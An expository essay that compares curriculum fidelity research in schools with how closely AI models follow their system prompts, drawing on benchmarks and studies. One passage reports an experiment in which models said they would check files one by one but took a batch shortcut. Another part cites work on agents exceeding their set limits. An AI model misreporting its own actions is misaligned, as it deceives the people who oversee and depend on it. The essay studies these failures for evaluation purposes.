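# Intended and enacted curricula as a model for how faithfully AI systems follow system prompts

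## Curricula, system prompts and the comparison between them

Education researchers call the curriculum that policymakers write the intended curriculum, and the one that teachers and students actually work through in class the enacted curriculum. They have studied the gap between the two for about half a century. Companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a similar gap. They write instructions for the model in ordinary prose, and the model follows them with customers in some respects but not in others. Whether the education research helps predict where a model will depart from its instructions depends on how closely the model resembles a teacher working from a written curriculum.

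### What a system prompt is and what real ones contain

A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a deployed model receives before any user message. It typically sets the assistant's name and role, the tools it may use, the format of its answers and the requests it should refuse. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe it as the main way product teams control an application built on such a model.

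Three parties influence what the model does. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and sets limits on how everyone else may instruct it. The operator, which may be a business, institution or person, puts the model into a product and writes the system prompt. The user types a message. If a school offers its pupils a homework helper that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the school is the operator and the pupil is the user. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to avoid content about real public figures and a user who asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A model that gives the system prompt priority should refuse. They add that the parties often cannot see one another's instructions in full.

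Sometimes one company fills two of the roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also runs the Claude apps, for which it writes a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt supplies current information, such as details about the company's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, which other businesses use to build on Claude.

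Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, so any broad survey of real ones has to rely on leaks. Patsakis and colleagues merged four online collections maintained by volunteers into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 after removing near-duplicates. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed 376 of the 407, and Anthropic had published the other 31. Nobody can say how complete or accurate the leaked prompts are. The corpus includes 155 prompts for chat assistants, averaging about 5,600 words; 108 for coding agents, averaging about 3,900; and 99 for narrow or embedded assistants, averaging about 1,400.

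Patsakis and colleagues cut the system prompts into paragraph-sized blocks and had a simple program assign each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best. About 58 percent of the words were in blocks about tools and protocol, such as which functions the model may call, how it should edit a file, and what it must do before it runs a command. Formatting and style accounted for 12 percent, safety policy for 5 percent, and the assistant's identity or persona for 3 percent. Of the 4,725 lines with emphatic words like NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concern tool protocol and 56 concern harmful content. The paper concludes that these documents are closer to configuration files than to statements of values.

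These figures are rough. In a check on 48 blocks, the program agreed with the reference label on 35, and it was right on four of the six blocks in tools and protocol, the category behind the main finding. Word counts are also a poor measure of how much an instruction matters. A tutoring or counselling product may depend more on a few words telling the model to be gently challenging than on a thousand words about file handling. The study also covers only the text of the instructions, not what any model did with them.

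One of its smaller findings bears on the comparison with teaching. In 286 of the files, the wording calls for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 files contain both an instruction to ask clarifying questions and an instruction not to. The conflicting instructions may apply to different situations, and the authors do not count them as proven contradictions. But in a running product, the model has to work out which instruction applies when.

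### Three curricula and the idea of fidelity

Education researchers distinguish between the intended, enacted and attained curriculum. The intended curriculum is what policymakers or curriculum authors want taught, as they set it out in standards, guides and materials. The enacted curriculum is what happens in the classroom, and the attained curriculum is what students have learned by the end. After apartheid, the South African government introduced a curriculum policy that gave group work a prominent place. Blignaut (2009), in *Intended and enacted curricula*, recounts a study of teachers in three schools who thought group work took too much time, including one who said she did it only twice a term. Her students may have missed something by working alone, or they may have learned the subject just as well, and neither the policy nor a record of her lessons would show which.

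The terms come from American curriculum research and international comparisons of school mathematics. Usiskin (2001), in *Is There a Worldwide Mathematics Curriculum?*, lists the five curricula that the education researcher John Goodlad distinguished in *A Study of Schooling*: ideal (scholars' beliefs), formal (syllabuses and textbooks), instructional (what teachers report), operational (what actually takes place) and experiential (what students learn). The Second International Mathematics Study, which tested students in the early 1980s, needed a simpler scheme. Valverde, in *Curriculum, International*, credits Curtis McKnight with proposing the three-part version in 1979, with levels named intended, implemented and attained. "Implemented" and "enacted" refer to the same level.

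The shorter scheme loses Goodlad's distinction between the ideal curriculum and the formal one. Usiskin pairs the intended curriculum with Goodlad's ideal one, but later studies in the series take it from official documents, which is closer to Goodlad's formal curriculum. The difference is often small for schools, but it may not be for system prompts, because an operator can want one thing and write another. A model that follows the text to the letter will then disappoint the person who wrote it. That fault arises between the ideal and the formal curriculum, before the model has done anything.

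TIMSS, the international study of mathematics and science achievement that succeeded the earlier surveys, still uses the three-part scheme. Bakan Kalaycioglu, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) applied it to data from 2023 in *Intended, Implemented, and Attained Mathematics and Science Curricula at the Eighth Grade*. Most countries' official curricula included all six algebra topics on the questionnaire for national coordinators. Teachers answered questions about a slightly longer list of algebra topics, and their answers implied that students had been taught 70 percent of them on the international average. Within countries, the correlation between the share of topics taught and students' algebra scores averaged only 0.04.

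That last number is easy to overinterpret. It relies on teachers' own reports and counts a topic as taught no matter how well the teacher taught it. Where nearly every class covers nearly everything, there is also little variation to correlate. The number doesn't show that teaching algebra is useless, but it does show that covering the items in a plan is a poor guide to what people get out of it. There is no obvious reason to expect better of a chatbot that covers every item in its prompt.

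Researchers who evaluate programmes in schools and clinics use the term "fidelity of implementation" for the degree to which practitioners deliver a programme as its designers intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, by Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, gives this definition for interventions generally. The *Glossary* of NREPP, a US registry of evidence-based programmes, counts teachers among the implementers and gives the example of a school prevention curriculum, where fidelity could include using the material with the right grades and age groups. Adherence is the part of fidelity that concerns only whether the implementer carried out the prescribed actions, and the term applies to a model as well as to a teacher. An adaptation is a change that the implementer makes to the plan, which may improve it or make it worse.

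Fidelity measures how closely teaching follows the intended curriculum, and educators disagree about whether high fidelity is good. Blignaut argues that policies written as specifications for teachers to carry out unchanged have failed to change classroom practice. Bakan Kalaycioglu and colleagues accept that a mismatch between the intended and the implemented curriculum is not always undesirable.

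### Setting the two side by side

The comparison pairs the parts of a school system with the parts of a deployed AI product.

| In a school system | In a deployed AI product |
|---|---|
| Curriculum author | Operator |
| Written curriculum | System prompt |
| Teacher | Model |
| Lesson | Conversation |
| Student | User |
| What the student learns | The user's outcome, such as a solved problem or a firmer decision |
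| Teacher education (loose match only) | Developer, who trains the model |

The last row has no exact match. Teachers bring habits and experience with them into the classroom. Martin and Kelly, in *Third International Mathematics and Science Study*, note that a teacher's own education, training and experience may greatly influence what happens in lessons, along with colleagues, the organisation of the school and the make-up of the class. A developer's training likewise gives a model its habits before it receives any operator's instructions. But a college of education has no further authority over its graduates' lessons, whereas the developer also sets rules that neither operator nor user can override, and so does some of the work of a ministry as well as that of a training college. The developer also shapes the model deliberately, at least in part, while much of what shapes a teacher is unplanned.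 Blignaut notes that many South African teachers had only ever seen the kind of teaching they received as pupils under apartheid.

Other rows in the comparison also fit imperfectly, though less obviously, because a teacher teaches one class at a time while a model may hold thousands of conversations at once.

No settled body of research tests this table. It is inferred from research on schools and research on language models, and a finding about teachers is at most a reason to look for the same thing in models. The closest existing work is *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026), which audits a career-reflection chatbot against its own system prompt and takes its notion of fidelity from health research, not from research on schools.

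Builders of AI tutors have made related checks. *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2025) used a second language model to judge how faithfully a tutoring agent's remarks reflected the teaching principles in its instructions, such as pitching help just beyond what the student can do alone. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) used a cruder method, counting telltale markers of each teaching strategy in 2,250 tutoring dialogues. When the prompt prescribed Socratic questioning, about 62 percent of the markers were Socratic; when it prescribed direct instruction, only about 10 percent were markers of direct instruction. Question marks counted as Socratic, so the second figure may reflect the choice of markers as much as the tutor's behavior. Such checks measure how closely a model follows its instructions, but they don't use what researchers know about teachers to predict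 where it will fall short.

### Why a written instruction is weak evidence of conduct

The question matters in practice because governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what these prompts achieve and how reliably. They then turned to policy documents and examined two cases closely.

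The first case is the United States' Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, under which federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor can demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 lists four kinds of further information that an agency may request, and system prompts appear under all of them except model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer an unstated assumption that reading the prompt is enough. Their second case is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for providers of the most advanced models to give evaluators a specification that includes the system prompt. The code does not address whether the prompt has stable effects or require a log of changes to it.

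The paper concludes that in both cases regulators treat the language of a prompt as a proxy for how the model performs. It calls the danger a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor hands over a prompt that reads well and nobody examines the model's behaviour. This criticism seems fairer to the American documents than to the European code, under which the prompt at least goes to people whose job is to test the model. But the American order also lists evaluations among the documents a vendor may offer. The paper's argument is about what these texts say, not how officials have applied them.

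The educational equivalent would be to accept a syllabus as proof of what a school taught, which few curriculum researchers would do. According to a benchmarking report from the 1999 round of TIMSS, the implemented curriculum differs from the intended one even in highly regulated education systems. For *Teachers’ accounts of their curriculum use*, Bradfield and Exley (2020) interviewed nine Australian primary teachers working under the same new national English curriculum and found significant differences in how they used it. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common such differences are, but they are enough to show that the same curriculum can be taught in quite different ways.

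A syllabus is still some evidence of what happens in classrooms. Valverde reports from the original TIMSS data that the intended curriculum, often through textbooks, was significantly related to what teachers taught and how much students learned. Neumann and colleagues accept that system prompts affect behaviour too. But a regulator who reads a system prompt learns more about what the operator wanted than about what users get.

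Prompts present an added difficulty, because the disclosed text may not be the whole text. Patsakis and colleagues matched five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, with safety policy making up the largest share, at 34 percent. The leaked ones averaged about 20,200 words, with 57 percent on tools and protocol and 9 percent on safety. The leaked texts are unverified, and much of the difference may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, so search instructions would be missing. In four of the five pairs, between 76 and 94 percent of the published wording appears verbatim in the leaked file. The published prompts therefore look like genuine extracts, roughly 15 percent as long as the leaked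 versions.

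## How the two gaps are measured and how large they are

To measure how far lessons depart from a syllabus, or conversations from a system prompt, researchers must examine them and decide what counts as a departure. Evaluators of school programmes have argued about this for decades, and people who test language models now face several of the same choices.

### Five dimensions of fidelity

Evaluators most often cite the five dimensions of fidelity that Dane and Schneider distinguished in 1998, but they cite them more than they use them. Montrosse-Moorhead's *The role of Implementation in Program Evaluation in PreK-12 Schools* presents a University of Connecticut review that counted how many of 111 studies from 2013 to 2015 measured each dimension.

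| Dimension | What evaluators look at in a school | Share of the 111 studies | Counterpart for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether the teacher delivers the programme as designed | 59.5% | Whether the model follows its system prompt |
| Exposure | Number, length and frequency of sessions | 24.3% | Number and length of conversations, and how many prescribed steps users reach |
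| Quality of delivery | Aspects of delivery that the programme does not prescribe, such as enthusiasm | 18.0% | Clarity, tone and tact where the prompt does not mention them |
| Participant response | How students respond to the sessions | 14.4% | Whether users answer, persist or leave |
| Differentiation | Whether the features that set the programme apart from the alternative are present | 0.9% | How replies with the system prompt differ from replies without it |

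The last column is an inference from the definitions, and some entries fit better than others. Exposure fits loosely. The operator's software gives the model the system prompt in every conversation, so the model never misses the equivalent of a training day, but users may leave early. If a prompt for a careers adviser prescribes five steps and most users leave after two, the model may follow every instruction that comes up and still deliver less than half of the plan.

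Whether a behavior counts as adherence or quality of delivery depends on whether the written instructions mention it. A teacher's warmth counts as quality if the manual never mentions warmth. But when an operator writes "be warm" in a system prompt, a cold reply is a failure of adherence.

Differentiation has the clearest counterpart, although only one of the 111 studies measured it. In a school, measuring it takes a comparison class and an observer. With a model, a tester can send the same messages with and without the system prompt and compare the replies. Without this comparison, high adherence doesn't show that the prompt had any effect. A model that is polite in 98 percent of its replies may have been just as polite without the instruction.

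Montrosse-Moorhead asks whether researchers favor what is easy to measure. The percentages are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if researchers thought adherence mattered most. About four in ten of the studies did not measure adherence either, at least by Dane and Schneider's definition.

A rival approach measures only the programme's "core components", the activities that are supposed to produce the improvement. For Measures of Academic Progress, a programme in which teachers test students regularly and adjust their teaching to the results, the criteria include whether teachers attended the training, used the test data in planning, and grouped students accordingly. An operator could similarly measure only the instructions that users' outcomes depend on, since a plain count of instructions gives a rule about bullet points the same weight as a rule about what to do when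 a user mentions suicide.

### Porter's alignment index

For the content of teaching, curriculum researchers often use an index that Andrew Porter set out in *Measuring the Content of Instruction* (2002). They divide the content into categories, record what proportion of the intended curriculum belongs to each, and do the same for what teachers taught. The index is

P = 1 − ½ Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where xᵢ is the intended proportion for category i and yᵢ the enacted one. It equals 1 when the two sets of proportions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The half is there because proportions add up to one. Time that a teacher adds to one topic has to come from another, so every shift appears twice in the sum.

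Suppose a mathematics curriculum assigns 0.5 of the year to algebra, 0.3 to geometry and 0.2 to statistics, and a teacher spends 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The score is 0.8 even though statistics has lost half its time. A teacher who made the opposite error, with 0.3 on algebra, 0.4 on geometry and 0.3 on statistics, would also score 0.8. So the index measures the size of the departure but not its direction or which topics lost time. It also ignores total time, so a class that met for half the planned hours could score a perfect 1 if the teacher halved the time on every topic. The score depends on the choice of categories too, since a researcher who merged algebra and geometry would get 0.9 from the same lessons. The index doesn't measure the order of topics or how well anyone taught them.

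The index could suit a system prompt that asks for a mixture, such as one telling a tutor to mostly ask questions, sometimes give hints and rarely give answers. But many instructions tell the model to always do something, never do something, or do one thing before another. If a prompt forbids the model to reveal customers' addresses, the intended proportion of replies containing an address is zero. A model that reveals an address in one of every hundred replies would score 0.99, which no operator would accept as a fair description. Testers of language models therefore usually check each rule separately and then decide how to combine the results.

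### Three rates for models

The simplest rules to check are those that a computer program can verify, with the same result every time. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) assembled 25 types of these rules, such as "write in more than 400 words", and built around 500 prompts that each contain one or more.

The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that the model followed. The all-rules rate is the share of responses in which it followed every rule that applied. For example, ten responses under the same five rules produce fifty verdicts. If five of those verdicts are failures, the per-rule rate is 90 percent. The all-rules rate is 50 percent if the failures fall in five different responses, but 90 percent if they all fall in one.

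Published scores are easy to misread for this reason, and many papers give only one of the two rates. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both for one benchmark, calling the per-rule rate the "micro rubric pass rate" and the all-rules rate the "overall pass rate". A developer can use the per-rule rate to see how often a typical instruction works. The all-rules rate is closer to what a customer gets, but it counts a reply that runs ten words over the limit and one that gives out a stranger's address as equal failures.

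Both rates usually describe a single attempt. A model's output varies between runs, so the same message can get a compliant reply on one run and a non-compliant reply on another. Researchers can account for this by running each task several times and reporting the share of tasks in which the model succeeds every time. Classroom research has no close equivalent, because a lesson changes the pupils and so can't be repeated under the same conditions.

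*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly. When models had to answer correctly across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4 percent as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

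The exam provides little direct evidence about system prompts, because visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers and only 13 of the families concern strict prohibitions or formatting instructions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the set is harder than a random sample of easy questions. The consistent score combines repetition with rewording, which makes it stricter than a score based on repetition alone.

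*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey and measurement of how models cope with many instructions, describes a study of countable rules that supports the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues presented the same instruction-following task in several close variants and gave credit only if the model handled all of them. GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, scored 18.3 percent below its ordinary score, and the worst model scored 61.8 percent below its own.

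An operator with thousands of conversations a day will see bad runs as well as good ones. A per-rule rate measured from single attempts can still predict the total number of failures quite well. But the operator cannot tell from that rate whether the failures are scattered over all requests or come from a few that nearly always go wrong, which the operator could find and fix.

### What teachers and models report about themselves

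Asking teachers what they did is the cheapest way to find out, and large surveys such as TIMSS have little choice but to do so. David Cohen's *A Revolution in One Classroom* (1990) is a well-known example of how such reports can mislead. Cohen observed a Californian primary teacher, whom he called Mrs Oublier, using the state's new approach to mathematics. She believed that she had transformed her teaching. Cohen saw new materials and activities, but he also saw her treat mathematics much as before, as a matter of fixed right answers with little for the children to explain or discuss. She was sincere, and her account of the materials was accurate, so a questionnaire about materials would have recorded high fidelity.

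In *Measuring Instructional Practice* (1999), Daniel Mayer compared algebra teachers' survey answers with observations of their lessons. Answers combined over many practices separated teachers who taught in the recommended style from those who did not reasonably well, but answers about any single practice were much less dependable. Self-reports are therefore more useful for measuring a teacher's overall style than for checking whether the teacher carried out one particular instruction.

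A model may also describe its own conduct, for example by writing that it has read every file or checked every source. When the model works through tools, such as a function that opens a file, the surrounding software logs each call, regardless of what the model writes. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares the model's claims with these logs. It defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model's text claims to follow a prescribed procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did.

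In the main experiment, Shin asked six models to check fifty files by opening each one individually. The models also had a tool that could process the files in a batch. Each model ran ten times under each of four framings of the request. In the 60 sessions with the default framing, no model opened the files one by one, although in at least 90 percent of them the model wrote that it would. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its default sessions but never complied. Shin connects this with the distinction that the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew in 1974 between the theory people profess and the theory their actions follow. That distinction would also describe Mrs Oublier.

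The zero compliance rate holds under the default framing but not under all others. The paper describes the default framing only with the words "check these files". The models' promises suggest that they were given a procedure, but it is hard to tell how clearly the request required it. Under a framing that included "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini complied fully, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 93 percent and Mistral Small 90 percent, while Llama 3.3 managed 10 percent and GPT-4o stayed at zero. Mentioning a deadline raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from zero to 100 percent, although a deadline might be expected to encourage shortcuts. In a separate experiment under the default framing, a single mid-session correction led to compliance in all 30 sessions. Because a few words can change the behaviour this much, it looks more like a default way of working than a settled refusal.

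Shin also varied where the instruction was placed, which may be the most useful part of the study for system prompts. Compliance was 26 percent when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65 percent when Shin repeated it in several places. Position explained 8.9 percent of the variation in compliance, and the wording of the request explained 35.8 percent.

The kind of procedure mattered even more. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97 percent of sessions when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4 percent. The masking task had no batch tool, so a shortcut tool cannot explain that failure. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like, and people like to see reasons, whereas masking data first adds nothing visible to the answer. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly because they did not vary the training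 reward.

Shin then tested whether readers could spot the difference without the log. Nine non-expert raters classified 29 items from the text alone. Fifteen of the sessions were compliant, and the majority identified none of them correctly. Language models given the same task were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three categories. Scoring from the log was right at least 95 percent of the time.

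The paper adds two theorems. One assumes that training rewards only the model's text, that users benefit only from its actions, and that the same text can accompany different actions. It follows that some models that earn the highest reward serve users worse than others that earn the same reward. To conclude that models will promise more than they deliver, Shin also has to assume that training favours agreeable promises and that shortcuts take less effort, which are empirical claims. Shin accepts that the result does not cover training that rewards a model based on its logs.

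The other theorem concerns detection. Let Y be the text, B the behaviour, and D = B − E[B | Y] the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict. If D is statistically independent of Y, no reader of the text, human or machine, can learn anything about D from it. This is correct, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem does not show how much of the behaviour the text does predict, and the language models' better-than-chance results suggest that it predicts some. The advice to keep logs is sound without the theorem.

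Shin is the study's only author, and its six models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026. *Empty Commitments* (October 2026) examines how models respond to requests they may be unable to carry out, such as setting a reminder or calling back later. When the models had to work out what their environment allowed, open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave a faulty reply in 45.9 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.4 percent. None of GPT-6.1 Sol's 5,860 responses falsely claimed that it had acted. However, GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, and promising a future action is a different task from reporting on fifty files, as models did in Shin's study. The two studies do not contradict each other, but the near-universal gap in Shin's default sessions should not be taken as a figure for current models.

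### How automated judges inflate scores

Testers cannot use logs or programs to determine whether a reply was gently challenging. Human readers can try, but they are slow and expensive, so testers commonly use a second language model as a judge. This lets them score compliance with rules about manner in thousands of cases, though the judge also makes mistakes.

Countable rules make those mistakes measurable, because a program can supply the right answer. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten such rules at once, each with a small program to check it. According to Kutomanov, with ten instructions the judge scored the model as meeting all of them about two times in three (0.657), while the programs showed that it did so about one time in five (0.213).

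A judge does not have to be very bad to produce such a difference. Many failing replies contain only one or two violations, and a judge that misses them will wrongly pass the whole reply under an all-rules score. The same judge would look much better on a per-rule score, because most of its verdicts would concern rules that the model did follow.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested for this weakness directly. They collected 6,011 responses from 16 models to 842 sets of instructions, used programs and human annotators to establish which instructions each response had followed, and had 22 judge models assess the same material. They scored the judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a judge's findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds. On the instructions that came with system prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.904 at recognising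 compliance and 0.662 at recognising violations. GPT-5.1 scored 0.869 and 0.595. People also did worse on violations, scoring 0.917 and 0.739.

Part of this difference arises because the responses followed 74.6 percent of the instructions, and rarer events, here violations, are harder to score well on. A judge that approved everything without reading it would score about 0.85 for compliance and zero for violations. Llama 3.3 70B did no better on compliance, scoring 0.845 over the whole benchmark, although it did catch some violations. A judge that scores high on agreement with humans may therefore still rarely flag violations.

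Wen and colleagues also found that judges did worse on constraints of style and situation than on objective ones, and worse as responses improved and the number of instructions grew. For system prompts, this means that judges are least reliable on the rules that most need a judge, and that a model's remaining failures become harder to detect as the model improves.

Testers can limit the effect of a judge's errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, combines mechanical checks with a judge. The mechanical checks give a minimum number of violations, because they count only those that leave a definite trace. The judge flags more, but some of these are false alarms, so the benchmark corrects the estimate using an audit of the judge's error rates. For every model, the corrected figure falls between the count from the mechanical checks alone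 and the count that includes everything the judge flagged. A range like this is less convenient than a single score, but it reflects the tester's uncertainty more accurately.

### Typical levels

The standard reference for programmes in schools and communities is *Implementation Matters*, a 2008 review by Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre that drew on more than 500 studies of prevention and health promotion programmes, mostly for children and adolescents. Programmes often achieved positive results with implementation at around 60 percent. Few studies reached more than 80 percent, and none recorded 100 percent for every provider. Durlak and DuPre also found that better implementation generally went with better outcomes. Their percentages mix different measures, such as the share of prescribed activities that teachers carried out and the share of sessions they held, so 60 percent is a rough marker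 rather than a threshold.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and its academic partners, comes closest to testing how models follow everyday system prompts. Experts wrote the conversations and, for each one, up to 20 criteria that the final reply should meet. Of the 1,645 conversations, 507 test whether a model follows its system prompt. These average about 11 turns and 10 criteria, and cover matters such as style, safety and tool use. The score is the share of responses that meet every criterion. The scores below date from November 2025 and include results with the models' reasoning at its normal level and at a minimum.

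| Model | Single-turn instructions, minimal reasoning | Single-turn instructions, normal reasoning | System prompts, minimal reasoning | System prompts, normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 83.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 78.5% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 75.9% | 52.9% | 53.8% |

Every model did worse with system prompts than with complex instructions in a single message. The system-prompt conversations are longer and have more criteria (about 10, compared with 7), so the table doesn't show that models give system prompts less weight. More reasoning helped three of the four models considerably with single messages, but it made a clear difference with system prompts only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models failed mainly because they thought too little about how to satisfy the instructions,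 more reasoning should help in both cases. Models may instead lose track of an instruction or give it less weight than something else in the conversation, but these scores don't show which explanation is right.

He and colleagues kept only conversations in which a model had already failed, so their benchmark is harder than ordinary use and its scores are lower. But they used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, which makes the scores too high if it misses violations. When they later needed a judge for training, an off-the-shelf model did not give the best results, so they trained their own.

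GPT-5's 73 percent and Durlak and DuPre's 60 to 80 percent measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that models and teachers are about equally faithful. GPT-5's figure is the share of replies that meet every criterion, while the school figures are mostly closer to a per-rule rate. If each of GPT-5's failing replies broke only one of its ten or so criteria, its per-rule rate would be about 97 percent, and if each broke all of them, it would be about 73 percent. The true rate must lie between the two, probably nearer 97. The rules also differ in how much they demand. A prescribed activity in a school programme may take a teacher half an hour and the cooperation of thirty children, while a criterion for a model may be that the reply contains no bullet points.

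Few newer scores isolate system prompts. The undated *AdvancedIF Leaderboard*, on a third-party site, gives Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 a single overall score of 85.0 percent. Scores are much lower on tests with harder material. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, takes its long instructions from real agent applications, and the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30 percent of them.

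The spread between models is also wide. In September 2026, *ScopeBench* found that the share of runs in which a model kept within its stated limits ranged from 34.4 to 86.7 percent across eight models. Adherence did not simply rise with capability, and the most capable models differed widely in how well they kept to their limits. Claude Opus 4.8 did lead Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both measures, by 10 points in raw capability and 35.6 points in adherence.

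## Procedures are followed more often than instructions about manner

An overall adherence rate does not show which instructions a model fails to follow. Research on school reforms has found that teachers take up new materials and lesson formats sooner than the way of teaching that goes with them, which would predict that AI systems follow procedures more often than instructions about manner. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this in the career-reflection trial that Nepal and colleagues audited. It usually kept its replies short when told to, but it almost never followed the instruction in its system prompt to challenge people gently. Some results for both teachers and models don't fit the parallel, and the two could show the same pattern for different reasons.

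### Mrs Oublier's lessons

The best-known classroom case is Mrs Oublier, a Californian teacher who believed she had transformed her teaching. She was responding to a state campaign that, according to Cohen's *A Revolution in One Classroom* (1990), aimed to replace mechanical memorisation with mathematical understanding. The American Federation of Teachers (1991) printed a somewhat different version of Cohen's essay in its magazine, with long descriptions of her lessons.

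California had issued a new mathematics framework in 1985. Under it, children were to handle real objects before working with written numbers, and to use estimation in all their calculations. They were also to discuss problems in small groups and explain how they had reached an answer, whether or not it was right. The state made publishers revise their textbooks and began to rewrite its tests.

Mrs Oublier taught second grade, and in her first year she followed the textbook while her pupils filled in worksheets. After attending a workshop, she adopted *Math Their Way*, a teaching scheme built on physical materials and activities. In the spring of 1989 she told Cohen that her revolution was over, and she mentioned nothing in her mathematics teaching that still needed work.

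Much had changed. In one lesson the children counted in base six, using the nonsense word "cat's eye" for six. Each child had a board with a white half for single beans and a blue half for cups of six. When Mrs Oublier clapped, the children added a bean and chanted the total, so that two beans were "zero cat's eye and two". At six they tipped the beans into a cup and moved it to the blue half. The class counted up to five cat's eyes and five, and back down to zero. The exercise was supposed to give the children a physical sense of place value and of carrying and borrowing.

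Mrs Oublier led every chant a fraction of a second ahead of the class, so a child who had not understood could follow her. If a child wasn't touching the beans, she went over and moved the child's hands. When the class switched from adding to subtracting, which Cohen thought was an obvious moment for discussion, she didn't ask for or offer an explanation. She told him afterwards that handling the materials helped the children understand what happens in addition and subtraction.

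Her other lessons were similar. She asked the class to estimate how many large paper clips would span one edge of her desk, but only the two children holding the clips could see both the clips and the edge properly. The class then accepted as "reasonable" one guess that was nearly three times the right answer and another that was a third of it. When children suggested sums that made 14, she wrote the correct ones on the board and turned down the others without discussing either. The desks stood in groups, as the framework recommended, but she used the groups to hand out materials and decide who went to lunch first. Cohen never saw the children discuss mathematics with each other as part of a lesson.

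In system prompt terms, Mrs Oublier followed the countable rules but missed the rules about manner. Her lessons ran so smoothly that the lack of discussion was easy to overlook, and Cohen admits that he saw the tensions partly because he had the framework in mind.

He also gives her considerable credit. He thinks it plausible that her pupils understood more than earlier classes had, though he had no direct evidence. He also argues that teachers can only move towards a new practice by mixing it with their old one, so she may have been partway through a change. Because the case covers one teacher in one school, it can show how a teacher adopts a new format without the way of teaching meant to go with it, but not how often this happens.

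### Larger classroom studies

The TIMSS 1999 video study covered 638 randomly chosen lessons, selected to represent eighth-grade mathematics lessons in each of seven countries, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Highlights From the TIMSS 1999 Video Study of Eighth-Grade Mathematics Teaching*. Researchers filmed each teacher for one complete lesson. The Japanese lessons dated from 1995.

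They then classified how the class solved each problem in public. "Making connections" meant explaining the mathematical relationships or reasoning involved, while at the other extreme the class heard only the result. *The Condition of Education 2003* gives the average share of problems per lesson for six of the countries.

| Country | Making connections | Stating concepts | Using procedures | Giving results only |
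|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0% | 8.1% | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| Australia | 2.4% | 20.0% | 41.3% | 36.3% |
| Czech Republic | 9.9% | 19.3% | 38.3% | 32.6% |
| Hong Kong | 12.2% | 24.3% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| Netherlands | 21.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Japan | 37.1% | 33.2% | 26.6% | 3.1% |

In American lessons, about nine in ten problems were solved by using a procedure or just giving the answer. This figure describes only the solutions, so it can't show whether teachers started with few problems about connections or started with more and simplified them. A later analysis of the same videos, *Implementing Eighth Grade Mathematics Problems in Six Countries*, found that simplification was at least part of the reason. Some teachers shifted a problem's focus to procedures or answers, or treated its concepts vaguely.

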